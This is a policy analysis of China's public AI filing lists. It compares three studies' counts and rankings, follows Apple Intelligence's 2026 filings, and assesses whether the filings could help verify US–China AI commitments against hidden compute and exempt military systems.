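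Schaefer calls her findings preliminary. She identified state ties through batch queries of Chinese state databases and checked only a sample of the results. She had DeepSeek's model assign each record to one sector, then reviewed 500 of its choices and found them fairly accurate but not perfect. She also expects a few duplicates. At least one total in the text is wrong. It gives 75 records for the three state telecom operators, but their separate figures of 41, 38 and 6 add up to 85. Schaefer also describes all 3,739 tools as "operating" in China, which the lists can't establish because the authorities don't seem to remove services that have closed.

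Qian used the same two kinds of table, updated to November 2025, and counted more than 6,000 records. She used the generative AI tables to identify who was developing models and who was deploying other people's, and the deep synthesis lists to see what kinds of product the leading developers were building. She warns that her datasets are not perfectly cleaned and may miss some entries. Her generative AI data also builds partly on Schaefer's, so their findings may agree because they share some of the same entries.

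Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 unique entries from 3,787 entities as of November 2025. About 76 per cent of the entities, or roughly 2,880, had only one entry. The other 910 or so averaged just over three each. The five entities with the most entries had 105 between them, less than 2 per cent of the total. The market looks very fragmented by this measure, but a chatbot with millions of users counts the same as a shop's virtual assistant.

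### Why the totals differ

The lists grew quickly between April and November 2025, which explains part of the gap between Schaefer's total and the other two. This growth can't explain why Pi and colleagues found fewer entries than Qian did in the same month.

The most likely reason is that they counted different tables. Pi and colleagues sort their entries into the seven categories of the online algorithm filing. Five of these cover non-generative functions such as search and ranking, and none is for large models. Pi and colleagues therefore seem to have counted all the algorithm filings, including the recommendation algorithms that Schaefer and Qian left out, but not the model filings or application registrations.

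The numbers support this. Generative AI made up 87.3 per cent of the entries in Pi and colleagues' data:

5,822 × 0.873 ≈ 5,080 generative algorithms

That leaves about 740 entries for other algorithms. Qian left those out and added the generative AI tables, which grew from 505 rows in spring 2025 to 1,183 at the end of the year. Had they grown at a steady pace, they would have contained about 1,030 rows at the end of October:

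5,080 + 1,030 ≈ 6,110

This fits Qian's "more than 6,000". The table sets out the probable make-up of each count.

| | Trivium China | Qian | Pi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records up to | April 2025 | November 2025 | November 2025 |
| Recommendation and other non-generative algorithms | Left out | Left out | About 740 |
| Generative algorithms | 3,234 | About 5,080 | About 5,080 |
| Model filings and application registrations | 505 | About 1,030 | Apparently left out |
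| Total | 3,739 | More than 6,000 | 5,822 |

The three totals are therefore compatible, but none is the number of AI models in China. Schaefer and Qian would count a chatbot three times if it had two algorithm filings and a row in the model table.

The choice of table also affects the figures for individual companies. Qian counts three models for China Mobile and five for China Telecom. Schaefer counts 41 and 38 records for them and ranks China Mobile first. Qian's figures come from the generative AI tables alone, while Schaefer's include the companies' many deep synthesis algorithms, such as ringtone generators and voice recognition tools. The lower figure in Qian's study, seven months later, therefore does not show that China Mobile lost AI products.

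### Alibaba's place in the rankings

The studies differ most visibly on Alibaba. It leads Schaefer's ranking with 66 records but is not in Pi and colleagues' top five, for which 15 entries would have been enough.

| Company | Trivium China, April 2025 | Pi and colleagues, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and its affiliate Ant | 66 | Not in the top five |
| Tencent | 52 | 33 |
| NetEase | 37 | Not in the top five |
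| Inspur | 28 | Not in the top five |
| Baidu | 24 | 19 |
| ByteDance | 20 | 23 |
| SenseTime | 19 | 16 |
| Xiaobing | Not in the table | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 2 |

Schaefer grouped subsidiaries under their parent company, while Pi and colleagues ranked "registered entities". If that is why Alibaba disappeared, its records must be spread over enough legal entities that none has more than 14. Its 66 records could be spread over as few as five entities, and the six that Trivium China prints as examples already belong to five: Cainiao, Tmall, DAMO Academy, DingTalk and the food delivery service Ele.me. Alibaba probably had more records by November. If they had grown as fast as the deep synthesis list as a whole, there would have been about 104, which would need at least eight entities, and a group of Alibaba's size has many more subsidiaries than that.

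The drop in Tencent's count from 52 to 33 is further evidence, since the lists had grown by more than half and the CAC rarely seems to remove anything. The later count must leave something out, such as Tencent's subsidiaries.

Omitting the generative AI tables could also lower a company's count, and DeepSeek's case shows this effect in isolation. Pi and colleagues found two DeepSeek entries in the algorithm lists and Qian found one in the generative AI tables, which add up to Schaefer's three. SenseTime's drop from 19 to 16 might have the same cause. But Alibaba would have needed at least 52 of the 505 rows in those tables for their omission alone to push it out of the top five, and no one has reported that it had that many.

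Grouping therefore accounts for most of the disagreement, and it would also explain why NetEase, which files for many separate apps, drops out of the second ranking. Schaefer's spreadsheet lists both the legal owner and the parent group, so anyone could settle the question by ranking the same rows both ways. Her ranking is the better guide to which corporate groups offer the most AI products. Pi and colleagues' ranking is more useful for identifying the legal entities answerable to the regulator.

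Neither ranking measures technical ability. Schaefer points out that NetEase has 37 records but, as far as she knows, has done nothing revolutionary in AI, while DeepSeek and Moonshot have three each.

### Private companies and the state

About 834 of Schaefer's records, or 22 per cent, belong to owners with ties to the state. Qian likewise finds that private companies have consistently filed most models and most deployments since 2023, and concludes that they, rather than the state, drive development.

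The 22 per cent figure depends on a broad definition. Schaefer included state-owned enterprises, companies controlled by government agencies, state research institutes, university-backed companies, state media and any company in which a state investment fund holds shares. Some of these owners have only a distant connection to the state. She counted Huawei and ByteDance as private, though she expected some readers to object. Reclassifying these two companies, the most controversial cases, would add 30 records and raise the share only to 23 per cent.

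State affiliation is also weak evidence of who did the technical work. Schaefer looked into several models from state-owned enterprises and found that most did not seem to be true in-house inventions. The oil company PetroChina, for example, built its Kunlun model with help from China Mobile, Huawei and the speech technology company iFlytek. State laboratories, by Schaefer's account, do work at the technical frontier, so their small share of the entries may represent a larger share of the research. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates had at least 30 records, and Pengcheng Laboratory had filed a foundation model with 200 billion parameters.

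The records are good evidence for a limited version of Qian's conclusion, that private firms provide most of the AI services open to the Chinese public. Her stronger claim, that these firms drive development, needs evidence about who funds and directs them, which the lists don't contain. A private company's entry looks the same whether it paid for all its computing power or got some through the "compute vouchers" that Qian says several local governments hand out. She also describes a wave of new developers in mid-2023 as "possibly state-coordinated". The state's share would presumably be higher if the lists included military and internal government systems.

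Schaefer's article is still useful evidence against the idea that China has a single national AI programme. If Beijing were directing companies towards one goal, fewer of them would probably file near-identical chatbots. Trivium China found 971 records with "large model" in their names, two years after Baidu's Robin Li complained that China did not need a hundred such models. Schaefer suspects that most of them are lightly modified copies of models like DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen.

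### General models or specialised products

Schaefer and Qian seem to disagree about what Chinese companies are building. Schaefer concludes that competition centres on core generative technology and has not yet moved far into particular industries. Qian writes that most leading developers are specialising for commercial uses, and that a minority of them build general text models like those of DeepSeek and Moonshot.

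Much of this disagreement comes from how Schaefer and Qian classify tools for making images, sound and video. Schaefer counted 939 records for general-purpose AI and 1,114 for multimedia, and treated both groups as foundational. Together they made up 55 per cent of all records. Her multimedia group includes face-swapping and voice-changing apps. Qian treats image, video and audio generators as specialised products and gives the example of virtual humans, the computer-generated presenters used in livestream shopping, which the four biggest technology companies all offer. If Schaefer had also treated multimedia tools as specialised, her foundational share would have been 25 per cent.

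Qian also looked mainly at the major developers, so her article is better evidence about the strategies of leading companies. Schaefer's percentages cover all developers and are better evidence about the range of products on the market. Outside the general categories, Schaefer found the most records in education (222) and healthcare (203), and only 11 in agriculture.

Schaefer also predicted that filings of foundational tools would slow down and industry applications would multiply as the strongest models won out. The rapid growth in application registrations supports the second half of her prediction. But model filings also rose, with more in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025. This doesn't completely refute her, since many model filings are for fine-tuned versions of somebody else's model, but the totals show no sign of companies leaving model-building to a few winners.

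### Five provinces

In both studies, AI filings are concentrated in Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu, which together have less than a quarter of China's population. The five account for 2,978 of the 3,739 records in Schaefer's data, or just under 80 per cent. Qian puts their share of development and deployment at over 80 per cent, and the top three's share at over 60 per cent.

| Place | Records in April 2025 | Share |
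|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 1,060 | 28% |
| Guangdong | 735 | 20% |
| Shanghai | 616 | 16% |
| Zhejiang | 381 | 10% |
| Jiangsu | 186 | 5% |
| Everywhere else | 761 | 20% |

The provincial counts in Schaefer's full table add up to 3,726, which leaves 13 records without a province. Some may belong to large state-owned enterprises controlled by the central government. The filing numbers of PetroChina's Kunlun and two similar models begin with ZhongYangQiYe ("central enterprise") instead of the place name used in other model filings.

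Qian's agreement with Schaefer is weak confirmation because their data overlap, and Pi and colleagues cite Schaefer for the concentration. Official figures provide a more independent check. Beijing had 279 model filings on 19 August 2026, according to a notice from the city's regulator reprinted in 北京日报. That was about 25 per cent of the national total at the end of that month, close to the 28 per cent in Schaefer's data, although she counted mostly deep synthesis algorithms.

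The city's own publicity is less reliable. In January 2026 the Beijing Municipal Government claimed 30 per cent of the country's model filings, and 35 per cent of filings and registrations together. Its 201 filings were 27 per cent of the 748 accepted by the end of 2025. Adding its 147 application registrations brings the combined share to 29 per cent:

(201 + 147) / (748 + 435) ≈ 29%

The city may have divided its newest local figures by older national ones. The error is modest, but it overstates the city's share, and Qian notes that many local governments cite such counts as a sign of how innovative they are.

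Provinces rank differently in different tables. Guangdong came second in Schaefer's records, with a fifth of the total, but it had only 47 application registrations by 20 April 2026, according to a headline that 第一财经 links to. That was about 9 per cent of the national total at the end of the month. Guangdong's companies may prefer to build their own models, or its local office may have been slower to process or announce registrations.

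The concentration is well established, but what it means is less clear. An entry's location is where the filing company is registered, and its engineers may work elsewhere. For example, Ele.me's number begins with a code for Shanghai, so its records count towards Shanghai even though its owner, Alibaba, has its headquarters in Zhejiang. Qian attributes the concentration to the five provinces' wealth, talent and rewards for filing. The counts are also a poor measure of a province's importance. A reader commented under Qian's article that Zhejiang has a relatively small share of the models but is home to DeepSeek and Alibaba.

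State-affiliated bodies account for a larger share of filings in provinces with few entries. They had filed three of Inner Mongolia's five records and four of Jilin's seven. These numbers are tiny, but they fit Schaefer's explanation that government-backed organisations are the main ones in such places with the money and political motive to build AI tools.

### Foreign companies

Trivium China identified 13 foreign multinationals with 19 records between them, or 0.5 per cent of the total. The Australian design company Canva had five, Amazon and Samsung had two each, and ten others, including IKEA, HP and the owner of KFC's Chinese restaurants, had one each.

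Most of these products support a business the company already had in China. IKEA's tool recommends and compares furniture in its shopping app, and GE Healthcare's tool answers engineers' questions about its medical equipment. Only Canva had filed a tool that it also offered to other businesses. Schaefer concludes that foreign firms were not competing in the generative AI market itself and attributes this to Beijing's technical and regulatory barriers and to political risk in their home countries.

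All 19 filing numbers in her list are in the all-digit format of an algorithm filing, so none of these companies seems to have had its own model filing in April 2025. Twelve of the numbers begin with Beijing's code and five with Shanghai's, which makes the foreign entries even more geographically concentrated than the Chinese ones. The other two are the French kitchenware maker Groupe SEB's record in Zhejiang and one of Amazon's two records, which is among the seven in the remote region of Ningxia.

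The true number of foreign products is probably higher. Schaefer didn't examine the ownership of every company, so she may have missed joint ventures. The writing tool Grammarly seems to have an entry, but a local consultancy may have filed it on Grammarly's behalf. Schaefer also couldn't tell whether Microsoft was still involved in Xiaobing, which is fifth in Pi and colleagues' ranking. Xiaobing began as part of Microsoft's Chinese research laboratory and later became a separate company.

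Even a complete count couldn't show how far the rules keep foreigners out, since unsuccessful applicants leave no trace in the lists.

Foreign companies have since begun to appear in the model filings. Qian found Tesla among the developers and deployers in the generative AI tables by November 2025, and services from Samsung and Apple followed in July 2026. The group is still very small, and all three companies, like IKEA and HP before them, mainly sell physical products and add AI to them.

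### DeepSeek before January 2025

When a company appears on the lists before it becomes important, that could mean the lists help to predict success. DeepSeek seems to be an example, since its first algorithm filing appeared seven months before R1. Pi and colleagues present patterns like this as a useful way for outsiders to observe the industry.

The seven months are a weak warning, though, because any company that offers a public chatbot will have an entry like this, whether or not it later has a breakthrough.

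To predict DeepSeek's success from the lists, a reader would have needed something that set its entry apart. The number of records would not have helped, because DeepSeek had three by April 2025, the same as Moonshot, and most companies in the lists have only one or two. Filtering for names containing "large model" would still have left 971 records.

As a better filter, Schaefer suggests looking for companies that offer their technology to other businesses through an API. They are more likely to be doing advanced work than companies that only offer an app to consumers, and the two groups can be told apart in the records. This reduced the field from about 2,000 companies to about 650. Even if DeepSeek was among them, a reader choosing one at random would have had about a 0.15 per cent chance of picking it.

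According to Qian, the start-ups Z.ai and MiniMax filed nearly a year before most of their rivals, which she takes as a sign of technical readiness and skill in dealing with the regulator. Both have since listed in Hong Kong, so early filing had some value as a signal. But DeepSeek filed in mid-2024, when most of the others did, so its filing date would not have singled it out.

Schaefer argues that with so many companies competing, DeepSeek was "more of an inevitability than an anomaly". The lists show that DeepSeek had hundreds of domestic competitors, which many foreign observers had not realised. But a crowded field doesn't guarantee that one company will match the best American models, and Schaefer made her argument after DeepSeek had already succeeded. In her article on finding the next DeepSeek, she names no candidate and says only that one may be hidden among the records.

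In 2024, the entry still gave people following Chinese AI a reason to look for the company's research papers and published models, and they had to judge quality from those.

### Apple Intelligence in 2026

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features for its own devices, had been available outside China since 2024. Observers already knew the product and were waiting to learn whether China would allow it. They could learn part of the answer directly from a filing.

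| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Apple completes its first filing, for iPhones |
| 15 July | The CAC lists it among seven phone-based services |
| October | News of network permits for iPhones with Alibaba's models |
| 4 November | Test version opens to developers |
| 9 November | Shanghai's regulator announces a filing for tablets and laptops |
| December | Planned public release |

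The CAC's notice of 15 July, reprinted in 新华网's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), listed "Apple Intelligence" first among the seven services. 快科技's *国行iPad/Mac能用上AI了！Apple智能备案新增平板、笔记本* (2026) dates the filing itself to 8 July, so the regulator published the entry a week after the filing. The Apple news site MacRumors took the notice to mean that China had cleared the service for launch.

Apple received only an initial clearance in July and needed further approval before it could offer Apple Intelligence to consumers, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). In October the South China Morning Post reported that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had recently given Apple permits to add Alibaba's Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang models to several iPhones. The ministry issues these permits under different rules from the CAC's,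 and a reader of the CAC's lists would not have learned about them.

Developers in mainland China with compatible iPhones could try the features from 4 November, according to TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026). That was 16 weeks after the notice. Apple planned the full release for December, at least 19 weeks after the notice. The July entry correctly indicated that Apple was preparing to launch in China, but anyone who expected the launch that summer would have been months too early.

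The entry was also a poor guide to the product's features. Hüber reports in *Qwen-Chatbot* that Apple's announcement on its Chinese website promised some of the earlier features, such as notification summaries and tools for rewriting and proofreading text, but not the new Siri AI. Apple's image generator, Image Playground, would also be missing, according to ChinaTechNews.com. A customer who knew only that "Apple Intelligence" had a filing might have expected the same features as in the United States.

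The lists were more informative about who was responsible. 凤凰网科技's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026) notes that the filing belongs to Apple Technology Development, a Shanghai subsidiary. Apple completed a full filing, not just an application registration, which suggests its service involves more than a link to Qwen. That fits a Reuters report from August that Apple had trained a model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the CAC may require a full filing for every service that runs on a phone.

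Shanghai's regulator announced the second filing, for tablets and laptops, on 9 November, according to 第一财经's *“Apple智能”生成式人工智能服务新增苹果平板、笔记本电脑两类场景，已完成备案* (2026). 快科技 reported in its headline that Chinese iPads and Macs could now use Apple Intelligence. 凤凰网科技 wrote more cautiously that the filing gave Apple a regulatory basis for bringing the features to those devices later. The second reading is better because the announcement gave no release date and the July filing had already shown how long the remaining steps could take.

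By then the lists mostly confirmed plans that were already public. China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026) had reported the schedule on 31 October, and Alibaba had said that Qwen would be part of Apple Intelligence on phones, iPads, Macs and the Vision Pro headset. The November filing also showed that officials had accepted two more types of device.

It also allows a more specific prediction than the July entry did. The two filings mention phones, tablets and laptops, but not desktop Macs or the headset. If the regulator treats each type of device as a separate addition, Apple will need to change its filing again, and another notice from Shanghai should appear, before it can offer the features on those products. If the features arrive on desktop Macs without a new notice, "laptops" was only a loose description of Apple's computers, and readers should be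 wary of drawing conclusions from an entry's exact wording.

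## Whether the filings could verify a promise about AI

Outsiders could trust the filings for Apple Intelligence because nobody involved wanted to hide the product. A government checking a rival's promise can't assume such openness, so it has to ask whether the filings would look any different if the rival were breaking its word.

### Transparency, declaration and verification

Transparency only means that outsiders can see some information, and the CAC's tables provide that transparency whether or not China has promised anything. A declaration is a party's own statement of what it has or does, made so that others can hold the party to it. Verification means checking the declaration, and the promise behind it, using methods that the party doesn't control.

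Some researchers define verification more strictly than others. The definition in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) includes "any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance". An American official who downloads the CAC's tables has begun verification in that sense. Under the stricter definition in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a mechanism should give one party greater confidence that the other is following the rules, typically by detecting violations.

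In arms control, a government tells another government or an international inspectorate what it has, and a false declaration can itself be a breach. China's filings are also declarations, but companies make them to their own regulator. Beijing publishes the tables under its own rules, not under an agreement with Washington, so it could leave a system out without breaking a promise to anyone abroad.

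Nuclear inspectors learned from experience that a declaration needs two kinds of check. Most states have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and they declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). By its own definition, the IAEA "independently verifies the correctness and the completeness" of what they declare. A declaration is correct if it is true of the material it lists, and complete if the state has left nothing out. *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, by Rockwood, who worked in the agency's legal office for 28 years, says that inspectors spent the first two decades concentrating on declared material at declared sites. Then, in 1991, Iraq's secret weapons programme came to light. Inspectors could have found everything in order at Iraq's declared sites without learning that the programme existed.

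The agency's members responded by insisting on completeness. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader and more routine access to information and places in the states that accept it. Rockwood stresses that the older agreements already obliged the agency to look for undeclared material, but gave it few tools for doing so. Even with the protocol, inspectors can't prove that a state is hiding nothing, as the agency's head, Hans Blix, acknowledged in the 1990s. But a thorough search that finds no signs of hidden work can justify a confident conclusion. The agency correctly reached such a conclusion about Iraq in 2003, when it found no sign that the weapons programme had resumed.

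Completeness is harder to define for the AI filings, because the tables could be complete under the CAC's rules and still omit most of what an agreement covered. The rules exempt military systems and models that only their developers use. A Chinese laboratory that keeps a powerful model to itself therefore has no duty to file it, whereas a nuclear state that failed to declare an enrichment plant would break its agreement.

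*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar division for agreements on large-scale computing. Inspectors would have to establish that a country's declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that it has no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. The filings might help a little with declared uses, but they can't help anyone find a hidden data centre because the published entries don't record where a model runs.

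### The argument for using the filings

Suppose an American official proposes to use the filings to check a Chinese promise about AI. The proposal depends on five premises:

1. The promise concerns systems that companies must file.
2. The filing records facts that bear on the promise.
3. The American government can read those facts.
4. It can detect false or missing entries by means that China doesn't control.
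5. The information arrives in time to be useful.

All five conditions have to be true of the same promise. If one fails, the filings may still be helpful background, but they can't verify the promise.

The promise must concern filed systems, so it can't cover many of the systems that worry governments most. The filing rules don't cover those of armed forces or intelligence services, or laboratories' unreleased models. A defender of the proposal could answer that negotiators can choose a promise that closely matches the filing rules, such as one about generative AI services open to the mainland public, and that some dangers do come from public products, such as a chatbot that helps a stranger design a pathogen.

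That answer works for promises about public products, but governments that choose their promises to suit the existing records could end up verifying what is easy to check instead of what matters. They would be like the man in a story Blix told, and Rockwood repeats, who looks for his lost key near a street lamp because it is easier to look there, even though he knows he lost it elsewhere.

The filing must also contain facts relevant to the promise. The published tests deal mainly with forbidden content, and there is no evidence that the CAC collects a figure for training compute. Many specialists would rather start verification with the hardware. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, summarises Baker's 2023 argument that checking AI could become about as manageable as checking nuclear arms if inspectors concentrated on things like chips.

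Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors first have to identify the models, data and code a developer used before they can run tests to check compliance with many different rules. A filing helps with this because it identifies the company and the product, and its confidential part names datasets and the person responsible for the algorithm. An inspector would therefore know whom to question and what to ask for. But one entry can cover a whole family of models, so if the company handed over a model for testing, the inspector couldn't use the public entry to confirm that it was the one in the app.

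### Who can read the files

The American government can read only the short public entries, while the self-assessments, test questions and details of training data stay with the CAC.

Beijing could share these files in confidence. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new checking tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets. But secrecy is only part of the difficulty, because Chinese officials would choose which files to share and could edit them first. The files would therefore be weak evidence about anything those officials wanted to hide.

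An intelligence service might obtain the files without China's help. These copies could be more believable than ones China shared, because companies wrote them to satisfy their own regulator, not to reassure a foreign government. They would still omit whatever the companies had concealed from the CAC, and the files would become less reliable once Beijing suspected outsiders were reading them.

### Detecting false and missing entries

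Foreign testers can check public Chinese products without Beijing's permission if they can open an account or download the weights. But the public entries contain few claims that a tester could disprove. Someone who signs up for a filed chatbot can confirm that it exists and that the named company runs it. To find a false statement about training data or safety tests, the tester would also need the confidential file.

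The tests are also less conclusive than those in nuclear arms control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can validate against objective standards. AI has no equivalent that detects harmful behaviour before it occurs. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), inspectors need to be as capable as the party they inspect when they assess an AI system's capabilities, but not when they measure physical material.

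Missing entries are even harder to detect, because someone has to find a system before noticing that it isn't listed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from the research group Epoch AI to estimate how much of the world's AI hardware outsiders can trace.

| Frontier AI chips worldwide | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All chips | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
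| Attributed to China, but to no particular company | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, a mix of small companies and unknown ones | 3.36 million | 17% |
| In facilities that Epoch AI has identified | About 3 million | 15% |

The chips attributed only to China aren't necessarily hidden, and Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, so a determined search would find more. But Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, which is roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each of the 1.12 million chips used as much power as an H100, they could fill about 110 facilities of that size.

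Methods that don't rely on the filings could narrow the gap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 of them, including some for identifying covert projects, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images could reveal computers on the seabed. Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work, all of which governments could start without inventing new technology.

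The filings could offer something to compare the findings with. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from PNNL, an American national laboratory, a former weapons inspector explains that any verification regime starts with a declaration, although Iraq's was "not the most reliable". A related argument for registering large generative models, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2023), is that nearly everyone who complies will mean no harm, so those who evade the requirement will stand out and may deserve a closer look.

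This reasoning works well for public services. If American officials found a popular Chinese chatbot with no filing under any name, they could reasonably ask Beijing why. But a missing filing wouldn't suggest evasion for the systems a government would most want to find, such as a model inside a military data centre, because nobody had to list them.

Officials also cannot measure how complete the tables are by checking them against a sample of systems they already know about. If they knew of 100 Chinese AI systems from other sources and found 98 of them in the tables, they could estimate 98 per cent coverage only for systems about as easy to discover as those 100. Secret systems are harder for foreigners to discover and less likely to have an entry, so the sample would make the tables look more complete than they are.

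### When the information arrives

An entry can take up to 80 days to appear after officials accept the filing, and the company has usually finished training the model long before then. The tables are therefore useless for verifying a promise to warn other countries before training begins, even if they are accurate.

Delay matters less if the promise is that every product must pass a certain test, because inspectors could examine last year's launches, and a company that expected this would have a reason to comply. But some violations can't be undone. If a company publishes a model's weights and inspectors learn three months later that it skipped a test of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, they can penalise the company but can't recall the copies.

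### Five kinds of commitment

The premises give different results for different promises. The table covers commitments that governments or companies have already made and two that researchers have proposed.

| Commitment | Made or proposed by | Main obstacle | Value of the filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Exempt systems | None |
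| Human involvement in major military action | Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Exempt systems | None |
| Alerts about serious AI incidents | United States and China, September 2026 | No record of incidents | Slight |
| Red-teaming, transparency and security at AI companies | Chinese companies, December 2024 | Relevant facts missing or confidential | Slight |
| Notice of very large training runs | Researchers | Filing comes after training | None |
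| Tests for biological or cyber misuse before release | Researchers | The filing standard has no such test | Some |

Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The filings can't help verify it, because they cover services for the public, not nuclear command systems.

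Even full access to the software might not show whether a human was really in control. An officer could formally have the final say but, with only a few minutes to decide, approve whatever a computer recommended. An inspector would have to know the procedure and see how officers followed it, which no nuclear power is likely to allow. Harack and colleagues rate the regulation of AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a "very limited" degree today, and still "limited" after five years of serious effort. The statement may have diplomatic uses, and *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, proposes it as a basis for talks on military AI. But the filings cannot show whether China is keeping to it.

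The filings leave out military systems, so they couldn't help verify the pledge on military AI that Trump and Xi reportedly made in 2026, even if its terms were clear. The two met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He referred once to "any military decisions" and elsewhere to major military actions and operations. A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle on its own would violate the broader version but might be allowed under the narrower one. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Until they agree on what it forbids, it would be hard for anyone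 to prove a breach.

The two governments had also agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither passage defines an incident. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes the one-page Chinese statement as light on details.

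If China promised to report incidents and then concealed one, the CAC's tables wouldn't reveal it, because they don't record incidents. The tables could help slightly in following up an incident that the Americans already knew about. If American investigators traced an attack to a public Chinese AI service, they could look up the company behind it and name that company when they used the channel.

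Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange needs little verification, because each side will know what it has received. American officials could compare a Chinese presentation with the published filing standard to see whether it contained anything new. But the standard wouldn't show them whether Chinese testers actually used the methods described in the presentation.

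In December 2024 a group of Chinese AI companies made safety commitments that closely resemble those that companies from several countries had made in Seoul earlier that year. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Zhipu was the only Chinese company that had signed the Seoul version. Both sets include red-teaming to identify severe threats, openness about what frontier models can and can't do, and internal structures to keep those models secure.

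The filings come closest to covering the promise about internal structures, since companies must give the CAC a confidential document on their security organisation and rules. But a company could satisfy the CAC with a good system for removing forbidden content while doing little to prevent the theft of its model. The filing standard doesn't require red-teaming, so an accepted filing isn't evidence that a company did any.

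Outsiders can check the promise of openness without the filings, by reading what the companies publish. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions an anonymous claim that DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing a model but doesn't say so in public. A single anonymous source is weak evidence, but if the claim is true, a company can run the tests and still fall short on openness, and its silence doesn't prove that it ran none. For these commitments, the tables mainly help outsiders find the signatories' public products, so that they know which ones to ask about.

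Of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five would require developers to report their use of computing power, and four would require them to get approval before training. The Chinese filings can't serve either purpose, because companies file for a public launch and not for a training run.

A rough calculation shows what inspectors would need instead. Assume that an H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training uses 40 per cent of that capacity. A facility with 10,000 chips, right at the limit of reliable satellite detection, could perform this many operations in 90 days:

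10,000 × (0.4 × 10¹⁵) × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁵

If an agreement required notice of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a developer would need about 32,000 such chips to finish a run of that size in the same time. Satellite images would probably show a building large enough to hold them, but not whether the chips were training one large model or serving millions of customers. A developer might also divide the work among smaller sites, which Harack and colleagues assume will become possible with little loss of efficiency. They think that after about five years of serious work, countries could verify rules on data centre computing, mainly with special hardware installed in the data centres.

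**Tests for dangerous misuse.** The filing procedure fits this proposal best. Baker and colleagues describe, as an example, a rule requiring developers to test how much frontier models increase access to weapons of mass destruction and, if the risk is too high, to reduce it before large-scale deployment. China's model filing already follows a similar order, with tests before launch.

The Asia Society paper suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest subject for early technical exchanges, because neither Washington nor Beijing wants third parties to gain such abilities. It describes cyber misuse as more sensitive, given American accusations of Chinese hacking. In both areas, it says, Beijing still lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

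China has people who could do some of this work. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, studied the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as the counterpart of the British and American safety institutes. The association doesn't appear to be set up to test models itself, but some of its member institutions do, and their tests include questions about making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues say the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. No published rule requires such tests for filing, so a filing number isn't evidence that anyone tested the model for dangerous misuse.

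American testers could examine the filed products they can access. This would show whether a model gives dangerous help now, but not whether the company tested it before release, since the company may have skipped testing a harmless model or used a poor test that a dangerous model passed. That gap matters if the commitment is to follow a testing procedure, but much less if it is to keep dangerous products off the market. At present, the tables can give outsiders a list of public products to test. They could provide evidence about the companies' own testing only if China added tests for dangerous help to its requirements and let others check the results.

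### What Beijing could enforce

The filings are much better evidence that Beijing could enforce an agreement at home. Private companies build most of the AI services open to the Chinese public, so a government that promised to restrict such services would need to know who the companies are, examine what they make and stop a launch if necessary. The CAC already does all three through the model filing.

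Many governments would have to build such a system before they could carry out an agreement. The nuclear regime also depends on national regulators. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes how international inspectors verify and report, while national bodies control safety and plant operations. The Asia Society paper warns that when leaders endorse talks without capable agencies behind them, the result is "a channel rather than a process". The CAC may lack expertise in catastrophic risks, but it has authority over companies and years of practice using it. The more than 1,200 accepted model filings are evidence that China could control its AI companies if it wanted to.

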